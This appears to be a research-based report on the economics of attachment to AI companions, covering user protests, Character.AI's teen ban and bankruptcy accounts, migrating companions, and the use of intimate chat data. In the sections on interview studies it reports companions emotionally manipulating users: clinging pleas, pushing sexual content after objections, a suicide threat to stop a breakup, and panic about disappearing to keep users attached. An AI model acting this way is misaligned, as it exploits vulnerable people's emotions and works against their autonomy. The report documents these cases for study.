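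Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. If so, leaving would mean abandoning the companion, and protest would be the only way to get it back. In the earlier worked example, the provider has the most room to raise its price when, as here, no rival will do. But people who post under #keep4o are asking to keep the model, and someone who quietly canceled and set up a new companion elsewhere had no reason to use the hashtag. One user wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", and many users may have switched without announcing it.

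Users protested again before the final retirement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice and said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over personality. When it took GPT-4o from everyone in August, it couldn't be sure how many subscribers would cancel. By February it knew how many people still chose the model and could see that few subscribers were likely to leave over it, so the second protest was less of a threat. The six extra months may also have made the loss easier for some people by giving them time to get used to another model.

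### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then reduced the limit over the following weeks. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company was facing questions from regulators and several lawsuits, at least one over a teenager's suicide. The ban wasn't an attempt to get more money from attached teenagers, since the company was giving up a product that they used heavily, some for as long as seven hours a day.

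When Character.AI withdrew teenagers' conversations with its characters, it still tried to keep them as users. They could make videos and stories with the characters, and the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped that they would move to these features. A teenager who missed a favorite character had a reason to try them. If many did so, the company would have used the bonds formed in those conversations to steer behavior. It hasn't published figures that would show whether this happened.

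Anand expected some users to leave. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, he said the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier safety measures, which included limits on romantic conversations, filters on characters and notifications about time spent. This is some of the clearest evidence in these cases that users leave when a companion service gets worse. But Character.AI offers millions of characters, and many teenagers may have tried them without forming a strong bond with any.

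But some of the teenagers counted as lost may have stayed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age rules as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age. A 16-year-old who opened a new account as an adult would count as one lost teenager and one new adult. Character.AI said it would estimate ages from behavior and use facial recognition or identity checks when other methods failed, which should make evasion harder. Other teenagers may have gone to rivals, as Anand acknowledged when asked about services that still allowed open-ended chats.

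Losing access could be serious for attached teenagers who obeyed the rule. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) had relied on the app to cope with mental health problems and lost access for being under age. Some teenagers accepted the need for limits but wanted the company to block sexual content and still allow emotional and creative conversations. The company might not trust a narrower rule like this, because one user reported telling a character that they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language and unwanted contact in the roleplay.

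Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but warned that the company hadn't addressed the psychological effects of cutting off young people who had become dependent. She wasn't arguing for keeping the chats, since her clients' lawsuits had helped bring about the ban. Her warning points to a problem for any safety rule introduced after people are attached, because removing a harmful product can itself harm them. Unlike the Replika and GPT-4o protesters, teenagers didn't win a reversal. The company also faced pressure from lawsuits and proposed legislation. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force from November 25.

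### When an app shuts down

When a companion app shuts down completely, users can't pay to stay. *Deletion, departure, death* (Jaime Banks, 2024) examines how users of the companion app Soulmate experienced its closure. According to Lai's summary of the study, some described the end as the deletion of software, others as a departure and others as a death. How they understood the companion affected what they did next. People who thought of it as a persona that could exist elsewhere sometimes tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who thought it belonged to that particular app were more likely to grieve a death they couldn't undo.

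In the earlier worked example, the most a provider could charge depended on whether the user would accept a rival's companion. Banks's findings suggest that this can depend on whether the user believes a rival's model could become the same character. Two users with identical chat histories might miss their companions equally but disagree about this. Users' reactions to a shutdown show which view they hold, but by then the provider has nothing left to sell them.

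Moving between services is common enough that people regularly discuss it in companion forums. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, identifies one group of posts about the limits of apps and moving to other platforms. The posts came from ten forums, including ones for Replika, Soulmate, Nomi and Paradot, and one called CharacterAIrunaways. A Paradot user praised the app because its avatar, unlike Replika's, would notice someone opening the app and start a conversation. These posts show that people consider alternatives and sometimes use them, but not how many still feel that they are talking to the same companion after a move.

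Lai suggests that providers plan for the end of a companion by offering archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. A user with a usable archive could try to rebuild the character with a rival provider, which would weaken the original provider's hold. Access to the old model would spare more people the loss, but unless the original provider releases the model for others to run, only that provider can offer access and set the price.

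## What users say about paying, staying and leaving

A cancellation or an angry post seldom reveals why a particular person kept paying for a companion or gave it up. Researchers have looked for the reasons in interviews and online discussions. The plainest account of a bond turning into payments appears in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of teenagers by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi. A Reddit user who had become attached to a companion explained, "I kept renewing the paid plan because losing access felt unbearable". (The team reworded the posts it quotes to protect people's privacy, so these are probably not the user's exact words.)

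This user was paying to avoid a loss, as someone with a high exit cost would. But the post doesn't show that the user overpaid, since people can dread losing something that is well worth its price. The user also didn't say whether the price had gone up.

### Attachment as dependence on a platform

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and searched them for signs of attachment or overuse. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then used clues such as mentions of exams or parents to judge whether each poster was probably aged 13 to 17, but nobody verified the ages. The model also picked out relevant passages, and the team discarded any that didn't match the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by topic, setting aside the 38% that fit no topic, and two researchers sorted the 53 topics they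 kept into seven themes.

One of these themes is that platform design turns emotional attachment into "technical and economic dependence". The dependence is technical because the company controls access, the model and the memory. One user had a panic attack when they woke up and found the site down. Another couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool.

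The dependence is economic because keeping the companion may cost money. Besides the user who kept renewing, the team quotes one who was seriously considering "spending money I did not really have" to see how a companion would develop without restrictions. This second account is weaker evidence of leverage because the companion was new, so the user had little shared history to lose, and the money was still unspent. A gamer tempted by an expensive new release might say much the same. Spending beyond one's means is worrying either way, but here curiosity may explain the temptation better than attachment.

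The theme covers 584 posts, about 15% of the total. It also includes complaints about updates, filters and data handling, and the keyword search favored posts that combined attachment with distress, so the 15% is not an estimate of how many teenage users pay because they are attached. Namvarpour and colleagues don't say how many posts mention paying.

### Companions that hold on

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, by Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker, covers far fewer people in much more detail. All 16 participants had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Chen and Hiniker recruited them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and interviewed each for about an hour. Thirteen also shared screenshots of their chats, which show what the companions wrote, although the participants chose the excerpts.

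Many of the companions asked users for care. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man complained to his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. Other companions escalated the relationship, steered conversations toward sex after the user had objected, or ended almost every message with another question.

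The most extreme case involved a character on Character.AI that threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had created the character, based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the company probably didn't write the persona. The relationship ended anyway, and the woman told the researchers she was now scared to try another AI partner.

Users could also reach the message limits described earlier while arguing with a companion. On the app BIMOBIMO, one woman's AI boyfriend would angrily "block" her, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so the limit interrupted the conversation when she most wanted to continue it. As with gifts, this can happen without the provider knowing which users are attached.

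Chen and Hiniker infer from accounts like this that platforms are developing ways to make money from users' efforts to maintain a relationship. They write of the "potential" for manipulative monetization, and that wording seems about right, because they quote only one participant on the link between arguments and payment and have no company records showing that anyone planned the quarrels. ChatGPT showed some of the same clinging behavior, so the business model of romance apps can't explain all of it.

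The tactics had mixed success. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams began to doubt her decision when her companion said goodbye, but that relationship has since ended. A 20-year-old man who wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

The same man is also the study's clearest example of a satisfied customer. He said that his companion helped his mental health and that "the $40 is worth it". He felt it understood him partly because it claimed to be autistic too, with a family that had disliked its autism. His payments alone couldn't show how much he was paying because he valued the service, because he had tried and failed to leave it, or because an invented life story appealed to him.

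Another participant moved easily among apps, choosing them for their images. He preferred Nomi to Replika for its realistic photos, then was drawn to Kindroid because it allowed explicit images and to a fourth app because its images were more explicit. A provider would have little power over a customer like this unless he became attached to one of the characters.

Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, four of them within three months. All ten continuing relationships had lasted longer than that. This could be because leaving gets harder as a bond grows, or because people who don't much like their companion give up early, and 16 people are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

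### What surveys ask about money

Surveys could show how common these experiences are, but not all of them cover money. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or personal purposes 80 questions, none about paying. The closest question was how they would feel about losing the chance to discuss personal matters with AI. The center did not ask what they would give up to keep it.

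The Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey helps put the interviews in perspective. Among the social users it surveyed, 27% said that AI at times seemed to want to keep them talking, and 6% said it discouraged them from talking with other people. Most respondents mainly used ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 1% mainly used Character.AI, so the figures may be higher among users of romance apps.

The people most likely to become attached may also have less money to spend. In the same survey, 24% of people with incomes under $50,000 had used AI when feeling lonely, compared with 15% of those earning $100,000 or more. Only about 2% of US households pay for AI, and many of them have high incomes, according to PNC Bank data reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*.

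The bank also found that few subscribers cancel. Most subscribers presumably use AI for ordinary tasks, so a companion user who keeps renewing may be behaving much like any other AI subscriber.

When surveys ask people why they pay for AI, they mostly give practical reasons. The German industry association Bitkom surveyed 1,003 people aged 16 and over in February and March 2026. Those who paid spent an average of €20 a month, €4 more than a year earlier, according to heise online's *Survey: Few private users pay for AI*. Two-thirds of them said they paid for more powerful models. osna.fm's *Survey Shows Rising Willingness to Pay for AI* adds that 40% paid for extra features and 36% for fewer usage limits or none. None of these reasons is explicitly about a relationship, but someone who subscribes to keep talking to a companion could have chosen extra features or fewer limits.

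Surveys could ask better questions by borrowing from the PRISM-X experiment, where Kirk and colleagues designed the bidding for subscriptions to draw honest answers. They told participants they would pick one model at random and compare the bid with what that model cost to provide. Anyone who had bid at least that much would get the subscription at cost, and anyone who had bid less would get nothing. Since a bid couldn't change the price, people had no reason to bid low in the hope of a bargain. A survey could ask companion users for two such bids, one for their own companion and one for an equally capable stranger. The difference would be a rough estimate of their switching cost, without the months-long experiment suggested earlier.

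Finding suitable people to ask would be harder. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) offered a $4 gift certificate to people in close relationships with AI chatbots and received 502 survey responses. They kept 43 after removing spam and poor-quality answers. Stigma is another obstacle. One of their 13 interviewees had told family members that the AI was for business, and might also hide the relationship from a pollster.

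### When users refuse new terms

Some users leave when a provider asks for too much personal data, even if they are attached. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, quote someone who left after refusing to hand over identity documents "just to chat to a trained model". They interpret this as a sacrifice by someone strongly attached to the service. A user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study also stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan to verify age.

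In 2026, several large Chinese providers restricted or withdrew companions that users had created, as new national rules on humanlike AI came into force. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89 RedNote discussion threads about this and paraphrased what people wrote. In its paraphrase, one user said that "verification or reasonable charges" would have been acceptable if established relationships could continue. This is close to saying that they would pay for the bond itself, but the user named no amount, and it is easy to promise money for something that is no longer for sale.

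Other Chinese users instead canceled subscriptions, uninstalled apps or declared that they would buy nothing more from the provider. Some suspected that ByteDance was closing down companions in its general assistant, Doubao, to push people toward Maoxiang, its companion app. They urged a boycott, and a few called those who moved to Maoxiang "traitors". Yuan and colleagues treat the suspicion as users' interpretation and offer no evidence of ByteDance's motives. If ByteDance did hope to move attached users to Maoxiang, some of the most strongly attached were the least willing to switch.

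Notifications can continue after a user decides to leave. A user quoted by Azam and colleagues had deleted a chat's history, turned off its "away messages" and archived it, but still received notifications from it on most days.

Many people don't want to leave, and say their companions have done them good. Five of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed valued having somewhere to talk without judgment, and three said the relationship had helped them work through trauma. One called it "the most healing one that I had until now". Several had human partners, and some said talking to the AI made them better company at home. Lee and colleagues didn't ask whether the price was fair. People who feel their companions have helped them might gladly pay far more than $20 a month, in which case the provider is charging them less than the service is worth to them.

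### Taking a companion elsewhere

Users can also try to leave the provider but keep the companion. At least six of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees had moved a companion from ChatGPT to alternatives including Claude, Grok, Gemini and, in one case, a local model. None of the 13 had set out to find a partner, so they hadn't chosen a provider with a long relationship in mind.

The usual method is to keep records outside the app. Members of the Reddit forum studied by Pataranutaporn and colleagues advise one another to save important conversations as logs or PDFs. Some people interviewed by Lee and colleagues kept detailed documents about milestones and the companion's character, often with the companion's help. When they moved to a new service, they copied over these documents and their custom instructions, the standing directions that tell a chatbot how to behave.

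Chinese users went through similar steps under time pressure. They asked each companion to summarize its own personality and their shared memories, reformatted old conversations for the new service, and then tested what the companion could recall.

| What the user does | What the user gains | What can still go wrong | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves chats and character files | A lasting record of the relationship | No service may reproduce the character well | Little skill, if the app allows copying or export |
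| Moves to another service | A chance to continue the relationship | The new provider can also change or withdraw the companion | Copying, rewriting and testing |
| Connects their own interface to a company's model | More control over records and settings | The company can withdraw the model | Some technical skill |
| Runs a model on their own computer | Control over the model and records | The character may be less lifelike, and the user must maintain it | A suitable computer and more technical skill |

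How much of a companion survives a move to another provider varies widely. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that a companion moved to Grok "still says all the same things", though "maybe a little less poetic". Another had to accept that the companion would be slightly different. If most copies were this good, the original provider would have little room to raise its price. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users commonly thought of a companion as separate from the service running it. One said, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid."

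Some moves in the Chinese accounts went worse. One user could still talk naturally with a companion after the move and found that it retained details from their earlier conversations. Another's companion no longer seemed aware of their past and described events that had never happened. A third said the companion's manner had changed and that it "felt like losing my lover for a second time".

This happens for several technical reasons. A new model can respond differently to the same character description, and a service may store old conversations without retrieving them when relevant. Some services also lack features that mattered to the relationship, such as unprompted messages from the companion. A user can therefore transfer the entire shared history and still lose the companion's familiar way of talking. But these users knew they were talking to a copy, and they may have looked harder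 for differences than they would have after an ordinary update.

Several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said their companions had encouraged them to transfer the character to another service, and some companions expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. Chen and Hiniker found companions using similar pleas to keep people talking. Such pleas bind users to the character, so the provider may lose a customer who believes the character can exist elsewhere.

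Users who move usually end up with another provider. One Chinese user worried that the new service might also remove companions or change its models. Another pointed out that people who build their own interface around a company's model can still lose access if the company withdraws it. Only a local model removes this risk. However, someone who had described such a setup said it rarely sent messages unprompted and took work to make it feel familiar.

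These studies probably overstate how easy it is to move, because they draw on forums where people exchange export tools and instructions. Beginners get help there; one Chinese user said another member had helped sort and save their conversations. But someone who has never told anyone about their companion is unlikely to ask for such help and may not know that moving is possible.

Users who are willing to rebuild a companion locally may lack the equipment. One replied to the suggestion, "I do not have a computer". Another user advised saving the records first so the companion could be rebuilt later. Whether users could easily save them depended on the provider. According to posts that Yuan and colleagues analyzed, the assistant Qianwen let people export their conversations before their companions disappeared, while Doubao did not.

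## What company accounts show about revenue from attachment

Interviews and forum posts show that some people keep paying for a companion because they dread losing it, but not how much money providers make this way. Most companion companies are private and publish little about their finances, so the best record comes from the bankruptcy of one of them, Character.AI. It filed in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, submitted a sworn declaration about the business. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the main figures.

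Adams could face prosecution for lying in a sworn declaration, so these totals are more reliable than analysts' estimates or company publicity. But Adams also had to explain to a judge why the company needed to sell itself, and so had a reason to stress its difficulties.

### Two hours a day for 44 cents a month

Character.AI had about 12 million monthly active users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, or about $0.44 per monthly active user, and made an operating loss of $8–9 million, or about $0.67–$0.75 per monthly active user.

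| August 2026 | Total | Per monthly active user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| All revenue | $5.3 million | 44 cents |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | 67–75 cents |
| Operating costs (revenue plus loss) | $13.3–14.3 million | $1.11–1.19 |

If all 12 million people had used the app for two hours every day in August, they would have spent 744 million hours on it, and the company would have earned 0.7 cents per hour of use. That is far below the 3 cents an hour that Ark Invest estimated companion apps earn from subscriptions alone.

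Actual revenue per hour is probably higher, because the two usage figures seem to describe different groups. The 12 million includes people who opened the app only once in August, while the "active users" who averaged 120 minutes were probably those using it on a given day. If a quarter of monthly users opened the app on a typical day, the total would fall to 186 million hours and revenue would rise to 2.8 cents an hour. Subscriptions alone would reach Ark's 3 cents only if no more than one monthly user in eight was active on a typical day.

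The 120-minute average may also be too high. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the same figure when it invested (*Investing in Character.AI*, 2023), but Adams's predecessor Karandeep Anand later put the average at 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. A lower average would raise the revenue per hour further but wouldn't change the 44 cents per user.

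Adams didn't give the number of subscribers. At $9.99 a month, $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 people, or 2.3% of monthly users. The real number would be higher if many had discounts or if the company reported revenue after app-store commissions.

### Why the company lost money

The loss reflects the cost of running the service as well as what users were willing to pay, so it doesn't show that attachment brings in little revenue.

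Computing was Character.AI's largest cost. The company spent $56.1 million on it from January through August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reading of the declaration. That is about $7 million a month, more than the company's revenue in its best month. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month.

Character.AI's advertising revenue in August would have covered only a little over a third of an average month's computing bill. Unless long conversations were unusually cheap to run or unusually good for advertising, free users who stayed longer probably increased the company's loss. Muldoon and Parke's claim that users become more valuable as they become more dependent therefore doesn't seem to hold for Character.AI's free users, at least at the advertising rates the company was getting.

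Litigation worsened Character.ai's finances. Families sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and the company settled several of these cases in 2026. Legal and regulatory trouble also put off investors. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Computing and staff alone cost about $9.5 million a month, against revenue of $5.3 million. Attachment may have caused some of the legal costs, since several of the lawsuits concerned teenagers' relationships with characters.

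None of this explains why revenue was only 44 cents per user.

### Why users paid so little

Many users were young and may have had little money; Anand said most were Generation Z or younger. But children under 18 can't account for much of the low average. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American ones. If a tenth of the monthly users were minors who brought in nothing, leaving them out would raise revenue per user only from 44 to 49 cents. Subscription revenue was also at its highest in August 2026, nine months after Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors. Students and young adults on tight budgets could explain more of the gap.

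A better explanation may be that most users weren't attached to a particular character. The company called itself an "entertainment platform" in its court papers, and it has millions of characters. The Decoder compares Anand's figure of 80 minutes a day with 95 for TikTok and 84 for YouTube, so people can evidently spend that long on an app without becoming attached to anyone on it.

The attached minority also had little need to pay. If 6% of monthly users were attached, the same share as the American adults who told Verasight they had felt a bond with a chatbot, that would be 720,000 people. This is more than twice the likely number of subscribers, so most attached users would have been using the free version. That is plausible because the free version included the conversations themselves. The $9.99 subscription offered faster replies, priority at busy times and extras such as voice calls,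 according to *Character.AI*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Replika, by contrast, reserves romance for subscribers. Character.AI's low revenue is therefore weak evidence of what its users would have paid to avoid losing a beloved character.

Cheap substitutes also limited what the company could charge. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer similar features at little or no charge because they profit when people spend more time on their other products. These substitutes would matter less to someone devoted to one character than to someone who likes trying many.

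Character.AI also waited until mid-2025 to launch in-app advertising and until early 2026 to launch in-app purchases, although investors were already celebrating two hours of use a day in March 2023. Advertising revenue then rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of August's $5.3 million in revenue, so in-app purchases either brought in very little or are included in the subscription figure. The company had barely begun to sell gifts and other extras, which should earn the most from attached users.

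### More subscribers at the same price

Subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Over roughly the same period, reported monthly users fell from 20 million to 12 million. Subscription revenue per monthly user therefore rose from about 3 cents to 23 cents, although the company may not have counted users the same way both times.

The company attributes its revenue growth to "increased marketing and other efforts". Its price seems to have stayed at $9.99, so the growth presumably came from new subscribers. Rijo had reported about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, half the number that August's revenue implies. In the theory of hold-up, by contrast, a firm earns more from its existing customers.

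Character.AI may have used a less visible form of hold-up by charging the same price for a service that cost less to run. Adams said the company had moved to less expensive computing capacity and begun adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Average monthly spending on computing fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7 million in 2026. Koebler says the company "enshittified" its product, a slang term for making a service worse to get more money from it. But part of the saving probably came from having fewer users and no longer training its own models, and a cheaper model isn't always worse. Subscription revenue kept growing through these changes, but it isn't clear whether existing subscribers put up with them or new ones replaced those who left.

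Character.AI's restraint on price is more surprising, because firms that need cash have more reason to raise prices for locked-in customers, as the financially strained supermarket chains did. By August 2025, Character.AI was considering a sale or new funding, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. To close its loss through subscriptions alone, it would have had to charge about $40 a month and keep all of its roughly 280,000 subscribers. It could have tried $15, but there is no sign that it did.

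Managers may have expected a price increase to make too many people cancel, which would be mild evidence against strong pricing power. They may also have worried about how an increase would look while the company was defending itself against bereaved families, or wanted to show potential buyers a growing number of subscribers. The company also still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), enough to cover about seven months of losses.

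### What bidders would pay

The bankruptcy auction let outside buyers bid on the expectation that subscribers would stay. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform, including all user accounts except those of minors, with a bid that Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

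The winning bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate, or $2.70 per monthly user. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023. A buyer sure that all 280,000 subscribers would pay $25 a month could expect an extra $4.2 million a month, enough to recover the bid in eight months if the platform otherwise broke even.

No bidder seems to have been that confident. But the low price also reflects the platform's losses, its legal risks and the departure of most of its staff, so we can't tell from it how bidders valued the subscribers alone. Disney, which had hired 66 of the 86 employees, bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, but not for the app or its users.

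### Replika, Chai and the rest of the market

If attachment brings in money, apps built around a single companion should earn more per user than Character.AI does. The available figures suggest that they do, but those for other companies are analysts' estimates.

| Company | Monthly users | Revenue | Revenue per user per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, August 2026 | 12 million | $5.3 million a month | 44 cents | Sworn declaration |
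| Character.AI, July 2025 | 20 million | $30 million a year | 13 cents | Sacra's revenue estimate |
| Replika | About 2 million | $24–30 million a year | $1.00–1.25 | Sacra's estimates |
| Chai | 6 million to over 10 million | About $40 million a year | 33–56 cents | Sacra's estimates |

Replika's estimated revenue per user is more than twice Character.AI's. This seems to be because a larger share of its users pay, not because each subscriber pays more. If all of Replika's revenue came from $69.99 annual subscriptions, it would have 340,000 to 430,000 subscribers, or about a fifth of its monthly users. Each would be paying $5.83 a month, less than a Character.AI subscriber pays. If subscribers instead paid $14.99 a month, they would make up about 7% or 8% of users, still at least three times the share at Character.AI.

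Attachment could explain the difference, but so could the kind of person who downloads each app. Replika attracts people who want a companion, and its free version lacks features that many of them want. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* argues that this model narrows Replika's market to people who will commit "before habit is fully formed". People who subscribe that early are paying for a relationship they hope to have and are unlikely to be paying to avoid the grief of losing one, though attachment might keep them subscribed later.

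Chai is more like Character.AI, with many characters and a large free audience, and it earns about as much per user. Its prices are typically 15–20% lower. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* attributes Chai's success partly to smaller models that cost less to run. Sacra's estimates don't include Chai's profits, so they don't show whether 33 to 56 cents per user covers its costs. Character.AI, at 44 cents per user, would have had to cut its costs by a little over 60% to break even.

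Linky, the character app with slot machines and random card draws, shows that selling extras doesn't guarantee high revenue. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Linky earned $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. People had downloaded the app more than 10 million times from Google Play alone, though many had presumably stopped using it.

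Character.AI went bankrupt while the companion market was growing quickly, so its failure is poor evidence that people won't pay for companions. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices between January and March 2026, over twelve times their total for the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

### The people who spend thousands

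Averages can also hide a few users who spend a lot. The best evidence about individual spending comes from a leak that researchers at the news site Cybernews found in 2025. An unprotected server had exposed messages, photos and purchase records from two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The leak affected more than 400,000 users, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025).

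Some of these users had spent as much as $18,000 on in-app currency, according to teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances* adds that most users spent modest amounts. The researchers thought the two apps had probably earned more than $1 million in total. If the total was close to $1 million, the average was about $2.50 per user, and one person who spent $18,000 spent as much as 7,200 average users combined, but provided less than 2% of the revenue. We can't tell how much the apps depended on big spenders without knowing how many there were.

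The purchase records don't show why anyone spent so much. A customer who spent $18,000 might have been in love with one character or buying pictures from dozens. Mobile games also have a few players who spend thousands of dollars, usually without any romance.

Until early 2026, Character.AI had no way to collect more than the price of a subscription from any user, so its accounts can't show whether some users would have paid more. If 1% of its monthly users had spent $50 a month on gifts for a favorite character, the gifts would have brought in $6 million a month, more than the company's entire revenue in August.

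Time spent on the app may be just as uneven. If a tenth of users chatted for eight hours a day and the rest for 80 minutes, the average would be two hours. Adams said usage "varies widely" but gave no breakdown. The developer of OpenCharacter, a much smaller app, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that its users averaged about 30 minutes a day.

### How many users stay

If attachment makes leaving painful, attached users should stay longer. The bankruptcy papers offer only a crude measure of this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that Character.AI put its total number of current and past users at about 163 million. About 7% of that number used the service in a given month, so most people who tried it evidently didn't form a bond strong enough to keep them there. We can infer almost nothing from these figures about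 how long attached users stay, however, because the 163 million may include duplicate accounts, people who looked once out of curiosity and teenagers who lost access to open-ended chats.

Churn among subscribers would be more useful, but it can't be worked out from revenue. Suppose the number of subscribers grew steadily from 139,000 in December 2024 to 280,000 in August 2026. The company would have needed about 17,500 new subscribers a month if 5% canceled each month, and about 49,000 if 20% did. Revenue would be the same whether customers were fairly loyal, as in the first case, or turnover was high, as in the second. The company's emphasis on marketing is consistent with both.

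### The number that would settle the question

A provider's accounts can show whether it has turned heavy use into revenue, which Character.AI mostly hadn't. Because the company apparently never asked its attached subscribers to pay more, its accounts can't show how much more they would have paid. Even if it had raised the price and earned more, its total revenue would not have shown whether attachment was the reason.

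Comparing how many attached and unattached subscribers quit after a price increase would settle the question. For example, a provider could raise its price from $10 to $15 and follow 1,000 subscribers of each kind who have used the app equally heavily and for equally long.

| Outcome | Attached subscribers who quit | Unattached subscribers who quit | Monthly revenue before | Monthly revenue after |
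|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bond adds pricing power | 100 | 500 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Both groups value the service equally | 100 | 100 | $20,000 | $27,000 |

Total revenue rises in both cases, but it rises more when the bond makes no difference. In the first case, revenue from attached subscribers rises from $10,000 to $13,500, while revenue from the others falls to $7,500. The evidence of leverage is the 40-percentage-point gap between the two groups' quit rates, which isn't visible in accounts that combine the groups.

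A provider could measure this gap fairly easily. It would have to ask subscribers about their attachment before announcing the price increase, since people who decide to stay might afterward describe themselves as more attached. It would also have to delay the increase for a randomly chosen group, to see how many of the more attached and less attached subscribers would have quit anyway. It would have to follow annual subscribers until their renewal dates.

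## What providers can do with intimate data

Character.AI took in only 44 cents a month per user, but it also kept their conversations. People talk with its characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When the company went bankrupt, it included those conversations in what it offered for sale. A provider can therefore gain from a user who has told it enough about herself, even if she never pays and would quit at the first price increase.

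### What a companion learns about its user

The provider of an AI companion can learn more about a customer than a shop, which records what she bought, or a search engine, which records what she looked up. If she is thinking of leaving her husband, the search engine may have a few queries about divorce lawyers, while the companion's provider may have six months of conversations about the marriage, including what she fears, whom she has told and which arguments made her hesitate. The companion can also prompt her to say more, because asking how her evening went is part of the service. Since the provider has her reactions to thousands of replies, it could work out what comforts her and what keeps her talking.

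Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that people on Character.AI discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and physicians. The company holds these chats along with users' profiles and IP addresses. It also holds risk scores that it assigned to users it had flagged, who may not know the scores exist.

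In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips compares companion apps with consumer DNA testing, another industry built on intimate data. One of its best-known companies, 23andMe, also went bankrupt. Both industries also collect information about people who never agreed to the terms of service. A customer's DNA reveals something about her relatives, and her companion chats reveal something about her husband or the boss she complains about.

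### Personalization, training and advertising

Companion users are most likely to want their data used for personalization. A character can't ask about Monday's job interview unless the provider has kept a record of it. But the provider can use the same record to bring back someone who has stopped chatting, and one small developer has already automated this.

Providers can also train models on conversations. According to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that users in the UK and EU could opt out, so users elsewhere apparently couldn't. Training is hard to undo, because deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have built its models on data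 it had no right to collect, and that the court should find out before anyone buys them.

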